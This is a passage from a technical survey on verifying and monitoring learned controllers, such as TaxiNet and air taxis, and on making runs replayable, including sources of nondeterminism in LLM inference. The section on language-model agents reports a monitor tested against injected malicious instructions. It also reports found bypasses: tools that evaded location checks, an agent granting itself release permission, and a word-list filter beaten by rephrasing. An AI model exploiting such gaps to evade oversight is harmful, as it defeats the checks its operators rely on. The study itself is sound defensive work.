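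The proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, and Katz and colleagues trained the generator on a 200-metre stretch of one runway. They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers after finding that extreme values gave distorted pictures. To see what the generator misses, they searched for the generated picture closest to each real training picture. In the worst match, the angle of the runway's edge was slightly off. This check is useful, but it cannot detect kinds of scenes that were missing from the training pictures.

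Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use a world model that generates an image from the system's state and physical quantities such as lighting. Because these quantities are physical, a proof covers a range of conditions an engineer can recognise. They tested the verification method on a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, dividing distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells.

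| Pictures | Verifier | Proved safe | Found a crash | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, older generator | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale, older generator | New method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, world model | New method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The new method first tries to find a crash by sampling, then looks for a proof by working forwards from the starting cell. Where that fails, it also works backwards from the collision, to show that the car cannot reach any state that leads to one. This backward step settled 3,774 of the greyscale cells. Of the undecided colour cells, 1,822 had not been analysed yet.

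The simulated car crashes often, mostly because it physically cannot stop in time. At full braking it decelerates at 7.9 m/s², so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. In about 32% of the grid, no controller could avoid the obstacle.

The computing time is more of a concern. The greyscale problem took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, even though the pictures are only 32 pixels square. For the colour problem, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original perception network with one that is easier to verify but less than half as accurate at judging distance. In about 10 hours they could verify 120 cells with a simple network of this kind, but only 10 with the more accurate original design. As with verified training, a team may have to choose between the network that drives better and the one it can prove something about. The world model was also trained on simulated pictures, and there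 is no proof that it matches a real camera.

**Assumption generation** starts from the controller and the aircraft's motion, allows the network to output any estimate, and works backwards from the failures to find which estimates must never occur. It needs no generator or error table. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* applies this method to TaxiNet with three position bands. When the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing right, the only safe estimates are the three, out of nine possible, that make the controller steer left.

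This gives engineers a requirement for the network that they can test on individual labelled images and that allows harmless errors. Based on the error rates in the paper, TaxiNet reports both bands correctly in only 31% of such cases but gives one of the three safe reports in 74%. Boeing is using these conditions to help write requirements for the network.

The method can also express the condition in terms of the estimates alone, so a runtime monitor can check it without knowing the aircraft's true position. With this monitor, the modelled system never breaks either limit, however badly the network performs. However, the monitor raises false alarms because it must allow for the worst-case position of the aircraft. The probability that it stops the aircraft approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. With 101 position bands, the calculation took 82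 seconds and produced a monitor with 301 states.

**Conformal prediction** is a statistical method that turns past errors into a limit on future ones. A team records some complete runs and notes the largest estimation error in each. With $n$ runs and an allowed failure probability δ, it sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

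With 99 runs and δ = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.4 metres, the error in a new run from the same conditions has at least a 95% chance of staying within 1.4 metres throughout. The team then uses reachability analysis to check that the aircraft stays on the taxiway under any errors up to that size. If it does, a new run has at least a 95% chance of being safe.

Errors within a run can be correlated to any degree, because each run counts only once. The runs must be interchangeable, which rules out recording in summer and operating in winter. They must also come from the closed loop that will go into service, because a new controller would fly the aircraft to different places and so give the network different images. The 95% is an average over possible sets of recorded runs, and an unlucky set of 99 can give a limit that holds less than 95% of the time.

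Conformal prediction still needs many runs to bound the probability of rare failures. The position $k$ cannot exceed $n$, so δ = 0.001 needs at least 999 runs and δ = 0.000001 needs at least 999,999. The method suits a team that has a few hundred real runs and wants a modest guarantee without a model of the camera.

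## Monitoring the system in operation and switching to a fallback

The guarantee from conformal prediction holds only while the aircraft operates in the conditions where the team recorded its runs, and the other methods above depend on similar assumptions. A runtime monitor can check some of these assumptions during operation. An alarm helps only if something safer can take over, so the monitor needs a fallback, either a simpler, better-understood controller or a safe state. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists four things a monitor can watch: the network's inputs, its internal state, its outputs and the state of the whole vehicle.

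### Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which the team trained and tested the component. A common detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes detectors of this type and their evaluation on airport images. For TaxiNet, a team could build one like this:

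1. Train the autoencoder on ordinary taxiway pictures until it rebuilds them well.
2. Score each new picture by how much the rebuilt version differs from it. A snowy taxiway should score high because the autoencoder has never learned to rebuild snow.
3. Score a separate set of ordinary pictures. The training pictures won't do, because their scores are unusually low and would lead to a threshold that causes too many false alarms.
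4. Set the threshold from the separate scores, and raise an alarm whenever a new picture exceeds it.

The conformal rule from the previous section gives the threshold. With 1,999 separate pictures and an allowed false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the 1,998th smallest score. A new picture from the same conditions has, on average, at most a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm.

Conformal calibration does not limit how many problems a detector misses. A detector that gave every picture a random score would meet the same guarantee and miss almost all the snow. The team has to test the detector on pictures of those problems to find out how many it catches.

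An unusual picture may be harmless. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) reports simulations of dirt on the camera of a network that does the same task as TaxiNet. Dirt in many parts of the picture made no difference, but dirt near the horizon or close to the front wheel could make the system fail. The proposed monitor locates the dirt with conventional software, compares its position with a map of the sensitive areas, and raises an alarm only if the risk is high and lasts. It would cause far fewer false alarms than a monitor that reacted to every spot, but the paper doesn't report how well it worked.

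### The network's uncertainty and internal activity

A network can also estimate its own error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that finds features of a runway in a picture and gives each one a position μ and an uncertainty σ. The training penalty for a feature whose true position is $y$ is, apart from a constant,

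$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma$$

If the network is 4 pixels out, the penalty is 8 when it predicts an uncertainty (σ) of 1 pixel, 1.9 when it predicts 4, and 3.0 when it predicts 20. Training therefore favours a σ that matches the error over one that is too small or too large. The team still has to check σ on separate pictures, where about 68% of the errors should be smaller than σ if they follow a normal distribution.

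The landing system then checks whether the features agree with one another, using a method adapted from GPS receivers. If the features are the four corners of the runway, each with two coordinates, the picture supplies eight numbers, while the aircraft's position and orientation take six. The system finds the position and orientation that fit best, divides each remaining mismatch by its σ, squares the results and adds them up. If the uncertainties are right, the total exceeds 13.8 only 0.1% of the time, so a larger total suggests that at least one corner is wrong. The check can't detect errors that agree with one another, such as when the network marks the four corners of a parallel runway instead.

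Other monitors use the network's internal activity. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tests this approach on OpenVLA, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A small classifier learns which activity patterns tend to precede a failed task. The guard in the TaxiNet model worked similarly, but it predicted errors on single images.

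### Comparing the network with another sensor

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes using a laser scanner to check the neural obstacle detector on an air taxi as it lands. Conventional software calculates the slope between neighbouring laser measurements and reports an obstacle where the slope changes sharply. If the software finds an obstacle in the landing path that the neural detector has missed, the air taxi stops and hovers. The software doesn't have to identify the obstacle, which keeps it simple enough to analyse fully.

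That analysis gives a range within which the scanner always detects an obstacle of a given size. The obstacle has to be wide enough for two neighbouring laser beams to hit it. If the beams are 1 degree apart, the gap between them at 20 metres is 0.35 metres, so the scanner will always detect a box at least 0.7 metres across at that distance. The guarantee excludes surfaces that absorb the laser, and bad weather shortens the range.

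### Rules about behaviour over time

He and colleagues write some of their monitor's rules in temporal logic. One rule lets the network's heading estimate go outside its normal range for up to two seconds, and another allows no more than three such excursions in 20 seconds. A third is meant to raise an alarm when a heading error above 10 degrees lasts about ten seconds:

$$\Box\,\bigl(\,|\mathrm{he}| > 10^\circ \;\,\mathcal{U}_{[0,9]}\;\, |\mathrm{he}| \le 8^\circ\,\bigr)$$

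Here he is the heading error in degrees, and $\mathcal{U}$ means "until": the left-hand condition must hold until the right-hand one does, which must happen within nine seconds. As written, the rule is wrong. A heading error of 9 degrees satisfies neither condition, so it causes an alarm immediately, even if the aircraft is turning back towards the line. A version that looks backwards avoids this:

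$$\Box\,\neg\,H_{[0,10]}\,\bigl(|\mathrm{he}| > 10^\circ\bigr)$$

$H_{[0,10]}$ means "throughout the last ten seconds", so the alarm comes only when the error has lasted that long.

Even the corrected rule could react too late. At 5 metres per second and 10 degrees off course, an aircraft moves 8.7 metres sideways in ten seconds, so one that started on the centre-line would pass TaxiNet's 8-metre limit before the alarm. The rule also uses the network's own heading estimate, so it can't detect an error if the network keeps outputting a straight heading. A safety rule must either use a measurement from another source or allow for the worst position consistent with the estimates, as the monitor from assumption generation does.

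### Counting false alarms

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per picture is too high for a system that checks 20 pictures a second. At 72,000 pictures an hour, it would raise 72 false alarms, and no operator would accept an aircraft that stopped that often.

The usual remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. Waiting for three would add only a tenth of a second. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would have a probability of one in a billion, which means about one false stop in 14,000 hours. But successive pictures are nearly identical, so a patch of glare that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another. Suppose each false alarm has a 95% chance of recurring in the next picture, while the overall rate stays at 0.1%. The 72 alarms an hour then come in about 3.6 groups, averaging 20 alarms each.

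| Alarms required in a row | Extra delay | False stops per hour if alarms are independent | False stops per hour if 95% repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 72 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.05 s | 0.072 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 s | 0.00007 | 3.2 |
| 116 | 5.75 s | practically none | 0.01 |

When alarms repeat, reducing false stops to one in 100 hours requires waiting almost six seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 5 metres per second travels 29 metres. Improving the detector would help more than waiting longer.

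Repetition also undermines the calibration. At 20 pictures a second, the 1,999 pictures in the earlier example could all come from 100 seconds of one taxi run, and the conformal guarantee wouldn't apply. It is safer to calibrate on whole runs, as in the previous section, using the highest score in each normal run. The guarantee then limits false alarms per run instead of per picture.

### The switch and the latest moment to use it

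In run-time assurance, also called the Simplex design, the learned component normally controls the system while a trusted monitor checks it. If the monitor raises an alarm, a switch hands control to the fallback. ASTM F3269-21 (ASTM, 2021) is a standard for this design in uncrewed aircraft. Developers write requirements for the run-time assurance system, add them to the specification of the larger system, and verify and validate them there. ASTM expects this to help regulators accept functions that are hard to certify by traditional methods.

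The approach saves work only if the monitor, switch and fallback are easier to verify than the network. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that the decision to switch can itself involve uncertainty, and may then be at least as hard to assure as the original component. The team also has to show that no failure of the learned component can disable the monitor. For example, if the network and monitor share a computer, the network could stop the monitor by using up the memory.

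The monitor must raise the alarm while the fallback can still work. For the air taxi, Bansal and colleagues limit the speed so that the vehicle can always stop within the distance at which its scanner is sure to detect an obstacle. If $D$ is that distance, $L$ the delay before braking starts and $a$ the deceleration, the highest safe speed is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

With a range of 20 metres, a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the speed limit is 8 m/s, because the vehicle travels 4 metres before it brakes and 16 metres while braking. If it can only decelerate at 1 m/s², the limit drops to 5.8 m/s. Bansal and colleagues therefore have the controller report its current braking ability during the descent, which lets the air taxi land faster than if the limit were always based on the worst braking ability. They didn't build the neural part of the system,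 so their work doesn't show how often the monitor would have to intervene.

The same reasoning shows when TaxiNet's monitor has to act. If the aircraft points θ degrees away from the centre-line and brakes in a straight line, the switch must happen while its distance from the line is still below

$$d_{\text{switch}} = 8 - \left(vL + \frac{v^2}{2a}\right)\sin\theta$$

At 5 metres per second, with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 1 m/s², the aircraft rolls 15 metres before it stops. If it points 10 degrees outwards, it moves 2.6 metres sideways, so the monitor must act before the aircraft is 5.4 metres from the centre-line. At 35 degrees, it would move 8.6 metres sideways and leave the taxiway even if it started on the centre-line. At half the speed, it would move only 2.5 metres sideways at 35 degrees. The team also has to subtract the monitor's position error, so a monitor that can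 be wrong by 2 metres has to act 2 metres closer to the centre-line.

In flight there can be even less time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. At that rate it would have hit the ground in less than nine more seconds, and a fallback that returned control to the unconscious pilot would have been useless.

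### The TaxiNet tests

Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace built such a system around the taxiing network. It had four monitors:

- The GPS monitor works out the distance from the centre-line by adding up GPS velocity measurements. The system prefers this estimate.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the centre-line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
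- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration measurements, starting from the last good position. The system uses it only when neither of the other two position estimates is available.
- The confidence monitor checks whether the picture resembles the training data. The system uses it to decide when it can return to normal after slowing or stopping.

The inertial monitor comes last because small errors build up quickly. An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² becomes a position error of 8 metres after 40 seconds, which is the whole width allowed on one side of the line.

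A contingency manager uses the best available estimate to command normal speed, slow or halt. It checks the aircraft's current position and where the aircraft would stop if it braked now. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. The team used formal specifications to generate the software that chooses a monitor and issues commands, along with proofs that the software was correct.

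Cofer's team tested the system with deliberately badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning pictures and had to steer at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon pictures and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace says the demonstration ran on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform with a simulated defect.

The tests show that the design can work when the network is bad and another sensor is good. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs, the false-alarm rate or the success rate, so the tests don't show how reliably the design works. The designers also chose the defects themselves.

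Monitoring the network is easier than steering the aircraft, because the monitor only has to determine whether the aircraft is safely inside the limits. A GPS estimate with a 2-metre error is good enough for that while the aircraft is near the line, but it would be a poor guide for steering.

### When there is no safe state

A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, though stopping on an active runway creates a new hazard. Once airborne, an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, and even an air taxi that can hover eventually runs out of power. In flight, then, the team has to rank the fallback options by the risk that remains after each one, and the best option changes during the flight. An aircraft on approach can climb away and try again only if it has enough fuel and engine power. A drone over a city might return home, fly to a cleared landing site or come down in the least crowded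 place it can reach.

The monitor then has to check both that the learned component is behaving properly and that at least one fallback option is still available. If a drone's battery will soon be too weak to reach the last landing site within range, the drone should fly there now, even if nothing has gone wrong. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of a system that assesses risk during a drone's flight and carries out a contingency plan automatically or through the pilot. The system runs independently of the autopilot.

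A fallback may also be safe only for a short time. He et al. suggest replacing the network's output with dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and direction, or stopping fully and calling a remote operator. Dead reckoning can cover a few seconds of glare, but its error grows, so the system must stop after a set time. If no fallback has an acceptable risk, a monitor can't make the component safe, and the team has to keep it out of that phase of operation.

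### Judging a monitor by the failures it prevents

Researchers usually judge detectors by how well their scores separate normal inputs from unusual ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that the results depend heavily on which unusual inputs the testers choose. A detector that easily tells pictures of taxiways from pictures of cats may still miss worn paint on a taxiway. Good scores are also misleading when problems are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of dangerous pictures and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If one picture in 10,000 is dangerous, the detector raises about 500 false alarms for each real one.

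*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) describes images for which TaxiNet's error was small, yet the aircraft went on to leave the runway. A detector trained to find large errors would miss these images. Comparing the outputs of several networks, a common way to measure uncertainty, also predicted the failures poorly. The paper instead used simulation to find the aircraft positions and headings that led to failure, and trained a detector on images from those states. When the detector raised an alarm, the aircraft slowed down, and TaxiNet took over again as soon as an image no longer triggered the alarm. In a test on one runway, this clearly reduced the set of states from which the aircraft failed.

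A follow-up paper, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), reports a serious gap in this kind of detector. Yellow lines on a runway caused TaxiNet to fail, and the detector often didn't predict these failures because its training data contained no yellow lines. The lines affected both the network and its monitor, much as some inputs caused several of Knight and Leveson's separately written programs to fail, so a team can't simply multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail. Monitoring also slowed the control loop from 33 to 25 cycles per second.

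Robot policies raise the same issue. The OpenVLA paper tests only how well internal signals rank runs after the fact, and recommends also measuring false alarms, misses and the usable warning time that remains. The team should set the alarm threshold using separate normal runs. The paper doesn't test a fallback, and it notes that repeating an action or aborting the task neither identifies the problem nor completes the task. For cars, *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of predicting when an object detector has missed something that matters for safety. The prediction still has to come early enough for the car to brake.

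If a monitor detects 95% of coming failures, 80% of those alarms arrive in time, and the fallback works in 90% of those cases, together they prevent about 68% of failures. The simplest way to measure the monitor's effect is to simulate each scenario twice, with and without it. Suppose the aircraft leaves the taxiway in 50 of 1,000 runs without the monitor and in 12 with it, and two of those 12 were safe without it. The monitor prevented 40 failures and caused two. The team should also count how many runs the monitor stopped unnecessarily.

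### Language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that plans a route or sends a file. Many guards check each call separately, but a series of harmless calls can together break a rule. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from military medical evacuation. An agent requests protected medical status for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list to include ammunition and then sends the aircraft across. Each step may be allowed by itself, but a protected medical aircraft must not carry ammunition.

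Their monitor checks where the aircraft and records are or could go, what has happened earlier and within what time, and what the text says. It tries each proposed call on a copy of a simulated world and carries it out only if the result breaks no rule. The check takes about five millionths of a second per call, excluding the language model's time. In a test with nine attacks and nine legitimate tasks, a guard that checked each call separately let through 67% of the attacks and blocked a third of the legitimate tasks. In its strictest setting, the full monitor stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate task. The team designed the attacks around its own rules, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

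A larger test used 400 simulated missions and a scripted planner that didn't know the rules. The planner broke the rules in 77% of missions without the monitor and in none with it, which puts the true violation rate with the monitor below about 1% for missions of this kind. The share of missions in which the record reached a medical facility fell from 100% to 85% with the monitor. In the 60 failed missions, no permitted facility was reachable, so refusing was the right decision.

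There is much less evidence for real language models. Kekatos and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on 12 missions in each condition. With malicious instructions added, the model broke the rules in six of 12 missions without the monitor and in none with it. No violations in 12 missions is compatible with a violation rate of up to 24%. The monitor also refused an average of 4.6 calls per mission when there were no malicious instructions, so it can interfere with ordinary work.

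Attacks on the monitor produced the most useful findings. Three tools could create or copy a medical record without triggering the location check. The agent could also grant itself permission to release a record and then release it. The team fixed both problems and added a test that the monitor refuses a forbidden location for every tool that can place a record. The text check remains weak because it looks for a fixed list of words, which an attacker can avoid by rephrasing.

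### Verifying the monitor

A monitor that crashes or misses an alarm because of a bug can be worse than none, because people rely on it. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer states the condition in a few lines, and Copilot generates a program in C, a language common in flight software. A monitor for the 5.4-metre switching distance could be this short:

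```
offset :: Stream Double
offset = extern "distance_from_line" Nothing

spec = trigger "halt" (abs offset > 5.4) [arg offset]
```

A stream is a series of values over time. At each step, the program reads the latest distance and calls the function `halt` if the distance is above 5.4 metres on either side.

The generated C code could still differ from what the engineer wrote. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, which checks each generated program. To cover runs of any length, it proves two facts about the Copilot and C versions. They start in matching states, and if their states match before any step and they receive the same inputs, they call the same functions with the same values and end the step in matching states.

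The tool found several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe memory access and C code that gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. Scott and colleagues also used it on monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team also tested the monitors' time and memory use, which the proof doesn't cover.

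The proof also assumes that Clang translates the C code correctly for the verifier and that functions such as `halt` don't interfere with the monitor's memory. It checks code without the optimisations that a team might use in the final system. By default, it shows that both versions of the monitor perform the same floating-point operations in the same order, but not that the rounded results are accurate enough.

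CopilotVerifier doesn't check whether the engineer chose the right rule. If the engineer used Copilot to write the faulty heading rule described earlier, the C program could pass every proof and still raise an alarm whenever the heading error was 9 degrees.

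## Making a run repeatable and replaying it to find a fault

After a monitor stops an aircraft, engineers have to find out what went wrong. Running the same scenario again may not reproduce the fault, because execution is nondeterministic and the aircraft may stay on the taxiway the second time. Engineers can remove some causes of this variation and handle the rest by recording a run in enough detail to replay it exactly.

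### Why identical runs differ

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, even in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic:

$$(0.1+0.2)+0.3 = 0.6000000000000001 \qquad 0.1+(0.2+0.3) = 0.6$$

The difference is tiny, but a controller that steers left whenever the offset is more than 0.6 metres would steer left with the first sum but not the second.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2022), in *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, point out that rounding alone doesn't make runs differ. The same operations in the same order give the same error every time, so something else has to change the order. The usual suspects are these:

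| Cause | How it could change a TaxiNet run | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Thread timing | The controller runs before the network has finished with the latest picture, so it uses the previous estimate | Run the parts in a fixed order |
| Message order | A GPS reading arrives before a picture in one run and after it in the next | Record the order and enforce it in replay |
| Clocks | A busy computer takes longer over one frame, so the simulator moves the aircraft further in one step | Use a fixed time step and a simulated clock |
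| Random seeds | The simulator draws different sensor noise | Set and save every seed |
| Arithmetic order | A new library version adds the same numbers in a different order | Keep the same versions and hardware |

Some causes of differences between runs are harder to spot. A route-planning program may find two equally good routes and choose between them arbitrarily. Radiation can also flip a bit in memory. This matters mostly in simulations that run for thousands of hours, and error-correcting memory largely prevents it.

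### How repeatable simulators are

Many driving simulators use game engines, which are designed more for smooth graphics than for repeatability. Chance and colleagues tested CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. They set up six scenarios at a T-junction, gave the cars and pedestrians fixed paths, and repeated each scenario 1,000 times. They also ran other programs on the same computer to vary its load. They aimed for a standard deviation of no more than 1 centimetre in any position, because an error of a metre could turn a near miss into a collision.

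Scenarios with only pedestrians repeated to within a billionth of a millimetre, but scenarios with cars varied more, even with a fixed time step, and the deviation reached 59 centimetres. Most of the variation came from collisions and from running the computer above about 75% of its capacity. In one scenario a car hit a pedestrian, and about five seconds later a second car that was not involved in the collision also began to stray from its usual path. When the team ignored everything after a collision and kept the load at 75% or less, the largest deviation was 0.98 centimetres. Giving the simulator priority over other programs helped somewhat, and tying it to one processor core improved repeatability by only 2%.

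Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, a team that made only 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no deviation. The standard deviation can also hide rare deviations, because it can stay below 1 centimetre even when one run in 1,000 is 30 centimetres off. It is safer to also check the largest difference between any two runs.

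These figures come from one computer and an old version of CARLA, so a team has to measure its own simulator. Chance and colleagues recommend running scenarios with and without collisions, fixing seeds and time steps, testing at several levels of load, and adding repeats until the worst deviation is clear. Their cars followed preset paths without driving software to make decisions, and adding that software introduces further variation.

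### Tests that pass and fail at random

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of the software. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, measured how common this is with Apollo. They generated 6,158 scenarios using eight programs that search for failures, and 658 of the scenarios ended in a collision. They then ran each of those scenarios nine more times. Each round of reruns reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions, but only 471 of the 658 (72%) happened in all nine rounds.

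If every collision had been equally unreliable, only about a third would have recurred nine times out of nine. Most of the 658 that did are therefore reliably repeatable, and the unreliable ones are mainly the other 187, which recurred between half and two-thirds of the time.

In one scenario, Apollo came up behind a car waiting at a red light. It usually stopped behind the car, but sometimes it pulled alongside, turned left from the wrong lane and hit the other car. It avoided the crash in 16 of 20 runs. Many software teams rerun a failed test and accept a pass, but that policy would usually miss a fault like this, because a test that fails 20% of the time will pass at least once in three tries 99.2% of the time. A single pass after a repair is also weak evidence, because the unrepaired software passes 80% of the time. The team would need 14 passes in a row to show, at 95% confidence, that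 the failure rate had dropped below 20%.

Apollo's behaviour varies because its parts run separately and exchange messages. The planner, which chooses the car's path, uses whatever messages have arrived when it starts, so a short delay elsewhere can give it different inputs. With the same inputs it always produces the same plan. Huai and colleagues therefore stopped trying to repeat the whole simulation and repeated only the planner's part of it:

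1. Record the messages between Apollo's parts during a full simulation.
2. For each plan, work out which messages the planner probably used. It can't have used a message sent after the plan, or one older than a message of the same type that it used for the previous plan.
3. Feed those messages to the planner alone, in order, and compare the new plans with the recorded ones.

This method reproduced 97% of about 231,000 plans exactly, whereas rerunning the scenarios reproduced an average of 0.5%. It also reproduced the faulty plan behind each of the 658 collisions every time. On Autoware, most of the reproduced plans also matched exactly.

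Huai and colleagues tried having the planner log its inputs instead of working them out afterwards, but this made the planner 23% slower. In a system whose faults depend on timing, a delay like that can make a fault disappear whenever someone tries to record it.

The planner test fails only if the planner produces the faulty plan again, so a modified planner passes as soon as its plan is different enough, even if the new plan leads to another crash. A team therefore still has to run full simulations after the repair.

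### Why a language model's answers vary

A language model always picks the most probable next token, or fragment of text, when its temperature, the setting for randomness, is zero, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. Horace He tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), published on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI lab Thinking Machines. He requested 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. Mahale (2026) recounts in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that all of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, then began to diverge.

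He found that the same request can give different results because the server processes it in batches of different sizes. A batch combines several users' requests, and its size depends on how busy the server is. For speed, the software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. The popular explanation was that parallel threads finish in a different order each time, but the model's calculation gives identical results when the server repeats it on the same batch. Willison (2025) quotes the post's observation that servers without graphics processors have this problem too.

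The rounding error is usually harmless, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where it can change the output. A model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A small rounding difference can reverse their ranking. The model then continues from a different sentence, and the rest of the recipe may change.

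Batch-invariant kernels solve this problem. A kernel is a small program that does one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers in the same order however many requests there are. With these kernels, all 1,000 of He's completions were the same.

They also slow the model down. The original version ran 61.5% slower than normal, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). LMSYS, which develops SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, reduced the average slowdown to 34% on two of the three versions it tested. In its tests, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode always produced just one. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging.

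By late November 2026 the feature was widely available, but operators still had to turn it on. *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for vLLM, another popular program for running models, lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware and more than 30 tested models. It still describes the feature as beta. Mahale notes that changing the graphics processor or the software version can still change the results, so a replay is only valid on the setup used for the recording.

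A team that runs its own model can take the simpler option of handling one request at a time with a fixed seed. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reports that a local model run this way replayed exactly. A flight computer that processes one picture at a time works under much the same conditions. A team that rents a model over the internet usually can't control how its requests are batched, and may not know when the provider has changed the model.

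### How to record and replay a run

With the avoidable variation gone, a team can record and replay a run as follows:

1. Choose the boundary. The software inside it will run again, and everything that comes from outside will come from the recording. For TaxiNet, the network and the controller could be inside, with the camera and GPS outside.
2. Record every input that crosses the boundary, including clock readings, random numbers and the order in which messages arrive.
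3. Save the exact versions of the code, network weights and libraries, and note the hardware.
4. Restore the state at the start of the recording, such as earlier estimates that the controller was averaging.
5. Run the software again on the recorded inputs, with no access to live sensors or the real clock.
6. At each step, calculate a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes, and compare it with the hash from the original run.
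7. Stop at the first difference, because later differences may only be consequences of it.

The first difference between the recording and the replay often indicates what went wrong with the replay. If the hashes of the picture match but the hashes of the network's estimate don't, the arithmetic has changed, and the team should check the library versions and the graphics processor. If the estimates match but the steering commands don't, the controller probably used an input that nobody recorded, such as the time of day. It is best to find such gaps by recording and replaying an ordinary run before there is a failure to investigate.

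Storing the recordings can be a problem. One TaxiNet picture is 216,000 bytes uncompressed, so 20 pictures a second add up to about 16 gigabytes an hour. A team can instead keep just the last few minutes and save them when a monitor raises an alarm, but then it also has to save the state of the software at the point where the recording begins.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, give four conditions for an exact replay. They wrote them for groups of language-model agents, but the conditions make sense for a vehicle too:

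- The task, starting state, code and settings are the same as before.
- The software inside the boundary is deterministic, so the same state and inputs always lead to the same next state.
- The recording contains every model answer, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state.
- The replay returns a recorded answer only if the request has the same content and the same place in the sequence as the original, and it also checks the hash of each step it reproduces.

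The last condition prevents a replay tool from returning a stored answer to the wrong request. Suppose an agent originally asked for the weather in Bergen but asks for the weather in Oslo during the replay. A tool that simply returned the next stored answer would give the agent Bergen's weather as if it were Oslo's. The replay would then show a run that never happened, so it couldn't explain the original failure. Luan and colleagues' tool stops at the mismatch instead of searching for a later record that fits.

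### Stored answers and live models

"Replay" can mean returning the model's stored answers or running the model again. Returning the stored answers shows exactly what the agent did and lets engineers test the software around the model. Running the model again shows what it would do now, and it may give a different answer. A team that has changed the model or its instructions has to run it again, because the stored answers came from the old version.

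*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recording tool with a replay mode that returns stored model answers. In ten test scenarios, this mode never called a live model. However, only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end, because NovaFabric stored the model's answers but didn't substitute the tools' responses.

Replaying a stored tool result doesn't repeat the tool's effect on the outside world. If an agent saved a file in the original run, the replay can return the message "file saved" without creating a file. If the agent then switches to live execution and tries to open the file, it will fail for a reason unrelated to the original fault. The team must either restore the outside system to its state at that point in the original run or make sure the live part doesn't depend on the missing change.

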